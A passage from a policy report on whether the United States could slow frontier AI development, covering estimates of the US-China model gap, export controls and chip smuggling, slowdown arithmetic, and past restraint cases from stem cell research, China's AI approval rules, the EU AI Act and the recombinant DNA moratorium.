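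Stelling and colleagues note that both the code of practice under the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI use the safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit. Under the Californian law, SB 53, large developers must publish a framework and can be fined for breaking it. The law does not make their commitments any stricter, and they may still change the framework if they publish the new version with a justification. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a month before Anthropic dropped its old commitment, and did not prevent that change.

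A waiting period could follow the same route. In annawang's design, a developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release a named version early, for example to counter a model already causing damage. The fingerprint would prevent a company from secretly substituting a different version, and the filing date would show when the wait began. The rule would cover only models that were above a minimum capability and substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so someone would still have to measure capability.

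A fourteen-day wait would still be a modest requirement. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) discussed allowing only AI models at least nine months old to assist with AI research. A company's findings from trying the shorter wait would help legislators choose between two weeks and nine months.

Pledges can also delay laws by giving politicians a reason to think the problem is under control. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, argued in September that AI companies could regulate themselves, and an accord with dates and auditors makes that easier to believe. It is too early to tell which effect will be stronger in the United States. Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions on AI development, and Democrats will lead the new Congress that meets in January 2027. By then the accord's first deadline will have passed, and legislators will be able to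 see which companies met it. Anthropic's waiting period will be useful to them only if the company publishes what it lost by waiting the 14 days and what its testers found in that time.

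## How far apart the United States and China are, and what a delay would cost

How long the United States could slow down alone without falling behind China depends on the size of its lead. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. If China continued at full speed, that lead would be enough for a short slowdown but not for the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. China's actual speed during a US slowdown is harder to measure than the current gap.

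### Measuring the gap

Testers measure the gap in months by finding an older American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one and counting the time between the two releases. CAISI (2026), the American federal testing centre, did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. It ran nine sets of tests in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results with a statistical method from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + exp(δ − θ)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is one unit better succeeds 73 per cent of the time. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

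CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method in July to a newer model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Epoch AI compares the two countries on its own index, which combines many tests into one score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight models with closed ones on cyber skills only. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November, gives Dan Wang's broader estimate for the leading companies.

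| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, nine sets of tests | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, similar tests | about 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tests | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
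| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | Leading American and Chinese companies | 6 to 9 months |

The gap looks much smaller in percentage terms. Stanford University's AI Index found that it had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October.

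A small percentage gap can hide a large difference because many tests are now too easy to separate the best models. On three mathematics tests that CAISI ran, GLM-5.2 scored between 95 and 99 per cent, and so did Anthropic's Mythos Preview, give or take a point. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview 80 per cent. An average made up mostly of tests like the first three would make the two models look nearly equal.

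### Why the estimates disagree

V4 Pro is only two months behind by DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI reproduced the company's score on one science test, so the disagreement seems to come mainly from the choice of tests. On a well-known public test of software engineering, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent against 81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on PortBench it scored 44 against 78. Developers may have tuned their models for public tests, or the questions may have leaked into the training data. A company can also report only the tests on which its model does best.

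CAISI belongs to a government that wants to be ahead, which is a reason to check its work. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and Epoch AI and the British institute also found gaps of several months. The agreement among the three is a good reason to discount developers' claims of parity. For example, Z.ai claimed in August that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity test, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026).

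The actual gap could be wider than CAISI's May comparison shows, because the comparison covers only models that the public can use. If an American company uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, while a Chinese company releases its model immediately, a public gap of eight months would be an actual gap of eleven. The actual gap matters more than the public one if companies are using their best models to build the next ones.

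The gap between open-weight and closed models was a fairly good measure of China's position in mid-2026, when the leading open-weight models were Chinese. But if a Chinese company kept its best model closed, China could catch up without that gap changing.

The size of the gap also depends on the date of the comparison. By mid-June, GPT-5 was ten months old, so if V4 Pro was still the best Chinese model, China was ten months behind. Then Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and in a day the gap fell to about six months. Converting a difference in scores into months is also uncertain. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by eight points on its index, and counted this as four months. But in its analysis of the frontier, it estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months.

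About six months is a reasonable estimate of the US lead over China in released models, but it could easily be off by three months either way.

### Chips, export controls and smuggling

The United States leads China by much more in compute than in models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American share of total capacity at 77 per cent and China's at 12 per cent, a ratio of more than six to one. Wang puts the ratio at about seven. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, puts it at about nine.

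China cannot easily make up the difference itself. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, and that China will probably need some smuggled chips to keep pace.

National totals may exaggerate the effect of this shortage on frontier models, because China needs only one company with enough chips to train them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argued that China could match the largest American training runs when those used about 100,000 chips. It also argued that matching them would become much harder by 2030, when a single run may need millions. If so, export controls will hold China back more in later years than they have so far.

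Some advanced chips also reach China despite the controls. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted in Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). This was the first time Huang had acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Nvidia's own investigation had found no proof that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, had smuggled chips, and the Justice Department was also investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

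The testimony confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't establish its scale. Remote access is another way round the controls. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). By RAND's figures, 11 per cent of the world's capacity is outside the United States and China. If Chinese companies could use half of that (a hypothetical share), the American advantage would fall from 6.4 times to 4.4 times.

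American policy has also been inconsistent. In August, Semafor reported that the Trump administration was relaxing restrictions on some chips while worrying about Chinese open-weight models. Three months later, the Commerce Department tightened its rules. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

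### Learning from the leader

Chinese companies have much less compute, but American companies "can't seem to pull away in capabilities", as Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes. One reason is that a follower can learn from a leader. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, in September 2024 without publishing the method. DeepSeek had a competitive model by early 2025. Just knowing that an approach works saves a follower from using chips on approaches that don't. DeepSeek then published its own method, so American companies could learn from it too.

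A more direct way to learn is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. In September, American federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that analysts attribute the companies' progress to greater efficiency as well as distillation.

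Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder suggests that the cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit the accusation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never took full control of a target in 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. A distilled model might well have this weakness, because its developer can copy only the answers the original gives, and American companies try to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks. But Moonshot may simply have trained its model less on cybersecurity, so the results are weak evidence of distillation.

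### The arithmetic of a slowdown

Suppose American companies lead Chinese companies by L months, meaning the progress American companies make in L months at their present speed. If American companies slow to a fraction q of that speed for D months, while Chinese companies move at a fraction r of it, the new lead is L + (q − r)D months.

If the United States leads by six months and moves at half speed for a year, then L = 6, q = 0.5 and D = 12. All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative. If Chinese companies keep moving at the old American speed, r is 1 and the lead is gone after a year. If r is 0.8, a lead of 2.4 months remains, and if r is 0.6, the lead is 4.8 months.

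An American slowdown would probably reduce r, because Chinese companies would have less to learn from. Suppose both countries now move equally fast, and a share h of Chinese progress is independent of American progress while the rest rises and falls with it. The Chinese speed during the slowdown is then h + (1 − h)q, and the new American lead is L − h(1 − q)D. The slowdown postpones (1 − q)D of American progress, which is six months in this example, but the American lead shrinks by only a share h of those six months.

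| Independent share of Chinese progress (h) | Chinese speed (r) | Lead after a year | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | none | 1 year |
| 60% | 0.8 | 2.4 months | 1 year 8 months |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4.8 months | 5 years |

The same slowdown therefore uses up the lead in one year or in five, depending on how much China relies on American work. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that governments should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate China's own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They consider distillation especially important because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to prevent.

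Nobody has measured h, but Parrack's figures allow a rough guess. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. A Chinese company relying on its own resources would then move at about 0.53 of the American speed. If h is 0.53, the lead after a year at half speed would be 2.8 months. The guess could be too low, because Chinese companies may use their chips more efficiently and the Chinese government could make them pool their chips. If three equal companies pooled theirs, the American compute advantage would shrink from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times.

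The calculation is also too optimistic about the first months, because Chinese companies would still have about six months of existing American work to learn from and might not slow down at once. If r stayed at 1 for half a year and then fell to 0.8, 1.2 months of the lead would remain after a year instead of 2.4.

The US lead would survive small slowdowns on almost any assumption. Forecasters estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would set back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, about 1 per cent of a six-month lead. Gould and Bostock estimated that a compulsory 60-day wait before using new models in research would delay superintelligence by 126 days, which could use up four months of the lead if h were 100 per cent and less than one month if it were 20 per cent. Amodei's extra year would require two years at half speed, and the lead would survive that only if h were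 below 50 per cent.

Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect a slowdown to let China win the AI race misjudge China's capabilities. The title refers to the American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than it did. Vagle's argument is convincing for a slowdown of a few months, but for a two-year slowdown it depends on how well China can develop AI independently, which nobody can yet estimate with confidence.

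Theft could make these calculations irrelevant. Parrack points out that if China can steal a model's weights or the methods behind it, it can erase much of the American lead overnight, however fast American companies move. Slowing down could even protect the lead if companies used the time to improve their security.

### What a lead in models is worth

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into compute, models and applications. The estimates of the gap in months cover only models, but a country earns money and gains military strength mostly from applications.

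Customers often choose a model that isn't the best. Weeks after GLM-5.2 appeared, AI researchers were still using it because it was fast and simple, according to Interconnects. CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests than the most competitively priced American model of similar ability. American companies still earn far more than Chinese ones, as Wang notes, so better models probably help sales. But American companies would not lose all of that business if their lead shrank by a few months.

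China is also relying less on having the best model. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on frontier models and China as betting on widespread adoption and on building AI into physical systems such as robots. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's approach partly to government policy and partly to the constraints on Chinese companies. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the survey found Chinese firms strong in this area. If China's bet is right, the United States could keep its six-month lead and still fall behind economically.

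Adoption needs chips too, because every answer a model gives uses compute. RAND argues that China's chip shortage prevents it from deploying AI as broadly as the United States. This is a reason to prefer a slowdown that limits research but leaves companies free to serve customers, as Parrack proposes. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left for running AI, 17 times China's 0.5. The ratio would be smaller if several American companies each needed half a unit to match China's research.

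It is less clear how a lead in models becomes a military advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why a slightly better model should decide a conflict when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* similarly disputes that the United States can secure lasting power through chips, cloud computing and frontier models. Unless AI begins to improve itself, these doubts are reasonable for most military uses, because an army has to buy, test and learn to use a system before a better model helps it.

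A lead of a few months already matters in cyber warfare. On a simulated company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours to attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and anyone can run it because its weights are open. American companies and their customers therefore have a few months to use the best models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. If a slowdown cut the lead to 2.4 months of progress at the old American speed, and China moved at 0.8 of that speed, defenders would have about three months. A government planning a slowdown could compensate by giving hospitals, utilities and software makers earlier access to the best models.

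## Whether national rules have cost countries their competitiveness

Estimates of how quickly a slowdown would use up the American lead are forecasts, but there is also evidence from cases where one country restricted a technology and others did not. The best measured case is American stem cell research, because economists could compare it with a similar field that the government did not restrict. China's approval rules, the EU's AI Act and the new American state laws apply directly to AI, but it is much harder to say what would have happened without them.

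### American stem cell research after 2001

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them destroyed an embryo, which made the research controversial. Laboratories keep populations of these cells growing and share them as "cell lines". In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on lines that already existed, but not on any created later. States, companies and donors could still pay for research on new lines. A scientist who used both federal and other money had to run two separate laboratories.

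*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the policy's effect by counting later papers that cited the field's early work. It started from 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Scientists in the United States had pioneered both techniques in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cells. For each field, the study compared later American papers with foreign ones before and after 2001.

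Suppose that Americans at first wrote one citing paper for every foreign one in both fields. If the ratio stayed at 1 for RNA interference but fell to 0.6 for stem cells, the estimated American loss would be 40 per cent. Comparing the two fields removes the effect of changes common to both, such as the growth of science in Asia.

By this measure, American output was about 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001 and 59 per cent below in 2002 and 2003. From 2004 to 2007 the shortfall averaged 29 per cent, and by 2007 it was too small to distinguish from chance. The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions made up only part of their loss. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners fell only in 2001.

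Other studies disagree about the size of the loss. Levine (2008), in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research*, found that Americans had written 36 per cent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells by the end of 2006, but 46 per cent of a broader sample of biomedical papers. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted papers up to 2010 and found no significant overall loss. The American share was 34 per cent, the same as in RNA interference research. Their count includes more years after the recovery. It also treats more joint papers as American, because it credits each paper to every country involved, whereas Levine assigned each paper to one country.

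The loss was clearest in the work that the policy targeted, the creation of new cell lines. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, found that from 2002 to 2005 the American share of this work was 15.8 percentage points below its share of the whole field. But Americans advanced in turning stem cells into specialised cells and in medical applications, so the policy steered American research as well as slowing it.

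These numbers can't isolate the effect of the funding rule. Papers take six months to a year to appear, so the August announcement can hardly have caused the fall in 2001. Doubts about funding after the 2000 presidential election are a more likely cause. Furman and colleagues also measured American output relative to foreign output, so some of the fall may reflect extra effort in countries such as Israel and Singapore. Papers are also a poor measure of commercial success, especially if some American research moved into companies, which have less reason to publish.

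The recovery is reassuring about competitiveness but discouraging for anyone who wants to slow a technology, because American scientists caught up by finding money that the rule did not cover and partners in countries that had no such rule. If the funding limit had been harder to get around, it would have slowed the research for longer and probably done more harm to American competitiveness.

### Britain's strict licences

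Britain permitted more of this research but supervised it more closely. Since 1990 scientists have needed a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority for any research on human embryos, whoever pays for it, and they may not study an embryo beyond 14 days of development. *Follow the Money* reports that approval could be laborious, although a leading scientist in Edinburgh thought the process had improved considerably by the mid-2000s.

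*Stem Cell Research Funding Policies and Dynamic Innovation* explains that anyone who created a new cell line under a licence also had to deposit it in the UK Stem Cell Bank, which shares laboratory-grade lines with other researchers. This condition may have helped British science, because other laboratories did not have to create their own lines.

Vakili and colleagues found that Britain produced 8 per cent of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells and 6 per cent of those on RNA interference. Ten countries with tighter restrictions, including Germany and Japan, produced 11 per cent of the stem cell papers and 25 per cent of those on RNA interference. Luo, Flynn and colleagues (2011), in *International Stem Cell Collaboration*, counted papers from 2008 on all kinds of stem cells and found 10.0 per million people in Britain and 10.2 in the United States. That count includes adult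 stem cells, so it is weaker evidence about the embryo rules.

Britain evidently kept its position under strict licensing, but the British government also funded the field and faced less controversy over it. These shares don't show how well Britain would have done with the same funding and no licences.

Levine cites uncertainty about policy as one reason some countries did badly. Most of the countries that fell behind had gone through long policy debates, and several had permissive rules by the time of the study. British scientists knew what a licence required, while American scientists had to guess what the next president or state legislature would decide.

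### China's approval before release

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, regulators apply this to nearly all public chatbots and image generators. Some suppliers to businesses must also file. Companies registered 151 algorithms under a related rule in June and August 2023, and 50 of those were for business customers, according to ChinaTalk's *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms*.

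*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers to explain how China's AI registration system works. A company usually begins with an ordinary algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. For a public chatbot, it must then complete a much harder filing. It gives officials accounts to test the model before release, and may have to adjust the model several times until they are satisfied. A company can't formally fail, because it can always change the model and try again.

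Scholars disagree about whether this is registration or licensing. For public services, the system works like licensing, because a company can't launch until the regulator accepts its filing.

To pass review in China, a company needs a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. The review typically takes two to five months, and a rejection can extend it to about a year. Agents offer to prepare the documents for roughly $2,000 to $11,000. That fee is small for a large laboratory, but a start-up could run out of money during the wait. Some local governments reimburse part of the cost. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) notes that Shenzhen, for instance, offers up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm.

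The first approvals were quicker. Eleven companies had reportedly received approval by 4 September 2023, less than a month after the rules took effect (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). The table combines later totals from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

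| Period | Newly approved services | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 |

The review did not prevent a large market from developing. China now has more than 700 million users of generative AI, according to ABC Color's *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026). But the regulator publishes only successful filings, so its totals leave out companies that gave up or never applied.

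Some observers had expected the rules to hold China back. When the draft appeared in April 2023, Fortune (2023) doubted that companies such as Alibaba and SenseTime could avoid serious harm. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) suggested that the demands of China's political system could hold back its AI more than limited access to American chips. Yet by 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. The gap might have been smaller without the rules, but they didn't stop Chinese developers from keeping up. Beijing had also softened the draft before the rules took effect, so the early warnings concerned a stricter policy than the one adopted.

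China's review has done little harm to its companies' competitiveness, partly because it delays public release but not research, and a company can launch abroad while it waits for approval at home. American developers also mostly don't offer their chatbots in China, so they couldn't take a Chinese company's customers during the review.

Approval can be a much larger barrier for foreign companies. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report that Apple had completed the filing to offer its AI features on tablets and laptops in China. That was in November 2026, two years after the features became available in the United States. The review may explain only part of the wait, because Apple also needed a Chinese partner to supply the underlying models.

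The Chinese record is less useful for predicting how much a safety review would delay frontier models. China's regulators have concentrated on political and social content, and ChinaTalk notes that they rarely emphasise dangers such as help with biological weapons. Checking whether a chatbot avoids forbidden subjects is easier than establishing whether an AI agent would escape human control, so a serious safety review might take longer than five months.

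### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A developer whose model poses a systemic risk must also test it, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the EU's approval to release a general-purpose model.

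The Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and assessing loans, were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and the European Parliament and the member states later agreed on new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in regulated products, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before the original deadline.

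The postponement came partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. The amendment also tightened parts of the law by banning more uses of AI and giving the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Postponing the high-risk rules matters to banks and employers but hardly affects the pace of frontier development, because the rules govern how organisations use AI. The delay also means that the rules can't yet have imposed their full cost on European companies. Companies still bear some of that cost early, because they have to prepare, and changing the deadline days before it falls penalises those that prepared on time.

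American companies have released several AI products late in Europe, but the best-known delays mostly involved laws other than the EU's AI Act. Google postponed its Bard chatbot there in 2023 after questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. Apple held back its AI features in 2024, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and brought them to European iPhones about five months after their American release. Meta withheld some of its Llama models that year, complaining about unpredictable regulation during a dispute over using Europeans' posts as training data. All three decisions came before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply.

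These delays deprived European customers of useful tools for months. They didn't necessarily harm European AI developers, who had less competition in the meantime. A country that cares mainly about adopting AI should therefore worry more about late releases than one that cares mainly about its own laboratories.

Europe is far behind at the frontier. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. But that gap existed before the EU's AI Act placed duties on general-purpose models. A shortage of compute is a more direct explanation, since the United States and China hold most of the world's capacity. European start-ups also have far less venture capital, which makes it hard for them to buy more compute.

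The EU's AI Act could have had an effect even before it became law. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and investors may have held back, or founders moved away, in anticipation. Britain offers a rough comparison, because it left the EU before the Act and has no equivalent law. Like the EU, it has no independent frontier developer on the scale of the American ones, since Google owns DeepMind. This suggests that scrapping the Act would not by itself give Europe such a company. The comparison doesn't show how much the Act has cost smaller European businesses, which need lawyers to find out whether it applies to them.

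### The American state laws

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects employees who report dangers.

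From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The Illinois law takes effect at about the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

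Nobody appears to have measured any slowing from these laws. By early December 2026 only California's SB 53 was in force, and according to Amodei, development had sped up that year. Progress might have been even faster without the law, but that is hard to test because all the leading American developers do business in California, which leaves no comparable American company outside the law. Comparing them with Chinese developers wouldn't help much, because chip controls and many other things changed at the same time.

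The likely cost is small enough that a study might not detect it. Suppose compliance takes 20 people at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. That would be 2 per cent of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold and 0.02 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. Neither expense would noticeably delay a training run. Audits could cost more, especially if an auditor found a fault that the developer had to repair, but the repair would also be a benefit of the law.

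Differences between state rules add some work for developers. A developer that has to report the same incident in California and New York will in practice work to the shorter deadline of 72 hours. That extra work is a fair argument for one federal standard, but not for having no standard.

### Which rules are costly

A rule's effect on a country's competitiveness depends heavily on whether it applies only to the country's own developers or to everyone who sells there. China's approval system and the EU's AI Act also apply to foreign sellers, so they don't by themselves put domestic companies behind foreign ones in the home market. A limit on research funding or AI training restricts a country's own developers but not foreign ones. The stem cell case is therefore the closest of these to an American slowdown, although it concerned a different technology.

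The stem cell case suggests that limits on research inputs harm competitiveness more than other kinds of rules. American stem cell research took about six years to recover from limits on federal grants, far longer than the roughly six-month American lead in AI. A limit on compute might also be harder to work around, because a donor can replace a grant but can't easily supply thousands of chips without the government noticing. If so, it would slow AI more reliably, but the country would also lose more ground for as long as its rivals carried on.

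Requiring approval before release harms competitiveness less, provided that companies can keep working while they wait. A review of two to five months would still take up much of a six-month lead in the models customers can buy, but it would have little effect on the lead in the models laboratories use for their own research. Start-ups would suffer most, and governments could help them by exempting less capable models or limiting how long a review may take.

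Disclosure rules seem to hurt competitiveness the least, but this is mostly inferred from the modest work they require, not measured. They also do the least to slow development. A government that wants to steer AI can therefore require disclosure with little fear of losing competitiveness, but one that wants to slow frontier research will probably have to accept a real loss of competitiveness or persuade other countries to slow down too.

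Predictability matters for every kind of rule. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that companies can develop AI faster under shared rules with clear review steps than under sporadic enforcement. The brief American ban on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is an example of such enforcement. The paper bases its argument partly on research on environmental rules, which can lead companies to invent cheaper methods. The comparison with AI is doubtful, because a company gains nothing from a delayed launch unless the review finds a problem. British stem cell licensing supports the argument better.

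## What past attempts at restraint between rivals achieved

A country that slows down loses less if its rivals slow down too. Scientists and governments have tried to arrange this for several technologies since the 1950s. In one case every laboratory seems to have kept the agreement, while in another a superpower broke a treaty on a huge scale from the start. The attempts differed most in how much a party could gain by cheating and how soon others would find out.

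### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University was preparing to join DNA from a monkey tumour virus to bacterial DNA. A colleague warned Berg that the combined DNA might get into human gut bacteria and spread cancer genes, and Berg stopped that line of work.

Berg's laboratory lost ground by stopping alone. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how his group had led the field. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, then overtook it by working with other genes and became the technique's legal inventors.

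The next pause began in July 1974, when Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking all scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria a type of antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Other research could continue. The pause was to last until an international meeting, which took place seven months later at Asilomar in California.

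Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that everyone observed the moratorium. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for an American bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan also says he knows of no violations. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a few breaches could have gone unnoticed. But academic scientists had little reason to cheat, because they gained credit only by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed them.

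About 150 people attended the Asilomar meeting, 60 of them from outside the United States. They agreed that most research should resume with precautions that matched the risk. *Trust in Science* explains that they could not study the hazards without making and handling the modified microbes, so the solution was containment. In mid-1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules with four levels of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. The rules also required weakened bacteria for some experiments. At one level of weakening, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

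Congress considered sixteen bills on recombinant DNA and passed none, so the NIH's main power was to withhold grants. That threat worked on academics. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules by inserting recombinant DNA into two patients abroad, and lost his position as department chair and several grants.

The rules came under more strain once there was money to be made. By 1977 several teams were racing to clone the gene for insulin. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that the winner could expect lucrative contracts with drug companies and probably a Nobel Prize. A researcher in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, though it turned out to be safe. The breach began as a misunderstanding, but Yi reports that the team kept working with the clones for weeks after learning they had broken the rules.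 They later destroyed the bacteria, and the public found out only when *Science* reported the breach that September.

Companies had more freedom because the NIH rules did not bind private research. Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded Genentech in 1976. The strictest rules concerned natural genes from animals and people, so Genentech synthesized an insulin gene chemically, which the rules did not cover. A rival team under Walter Gilbert at Harvard had to take its experiments to a maximum-containment laboratory in Britain. Genentech's bacteria produced human insulin in 1978, and the NIH began to relax its rules late that year. Yi argues that the race might have ended differently without Asilomar. The rules did little harm to American biotechnology as a whole, but they helped Genentech beat its American rival.

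The hazards feared from recombinant DNA never appeared. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. The pause therefore probably prevented little harm, though nobody could have known that in 1974. It also held back little research, because it was short and narrow, and the rules that followed became looser as evidence came in.

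### The halt in Cambridge, Massachusetts

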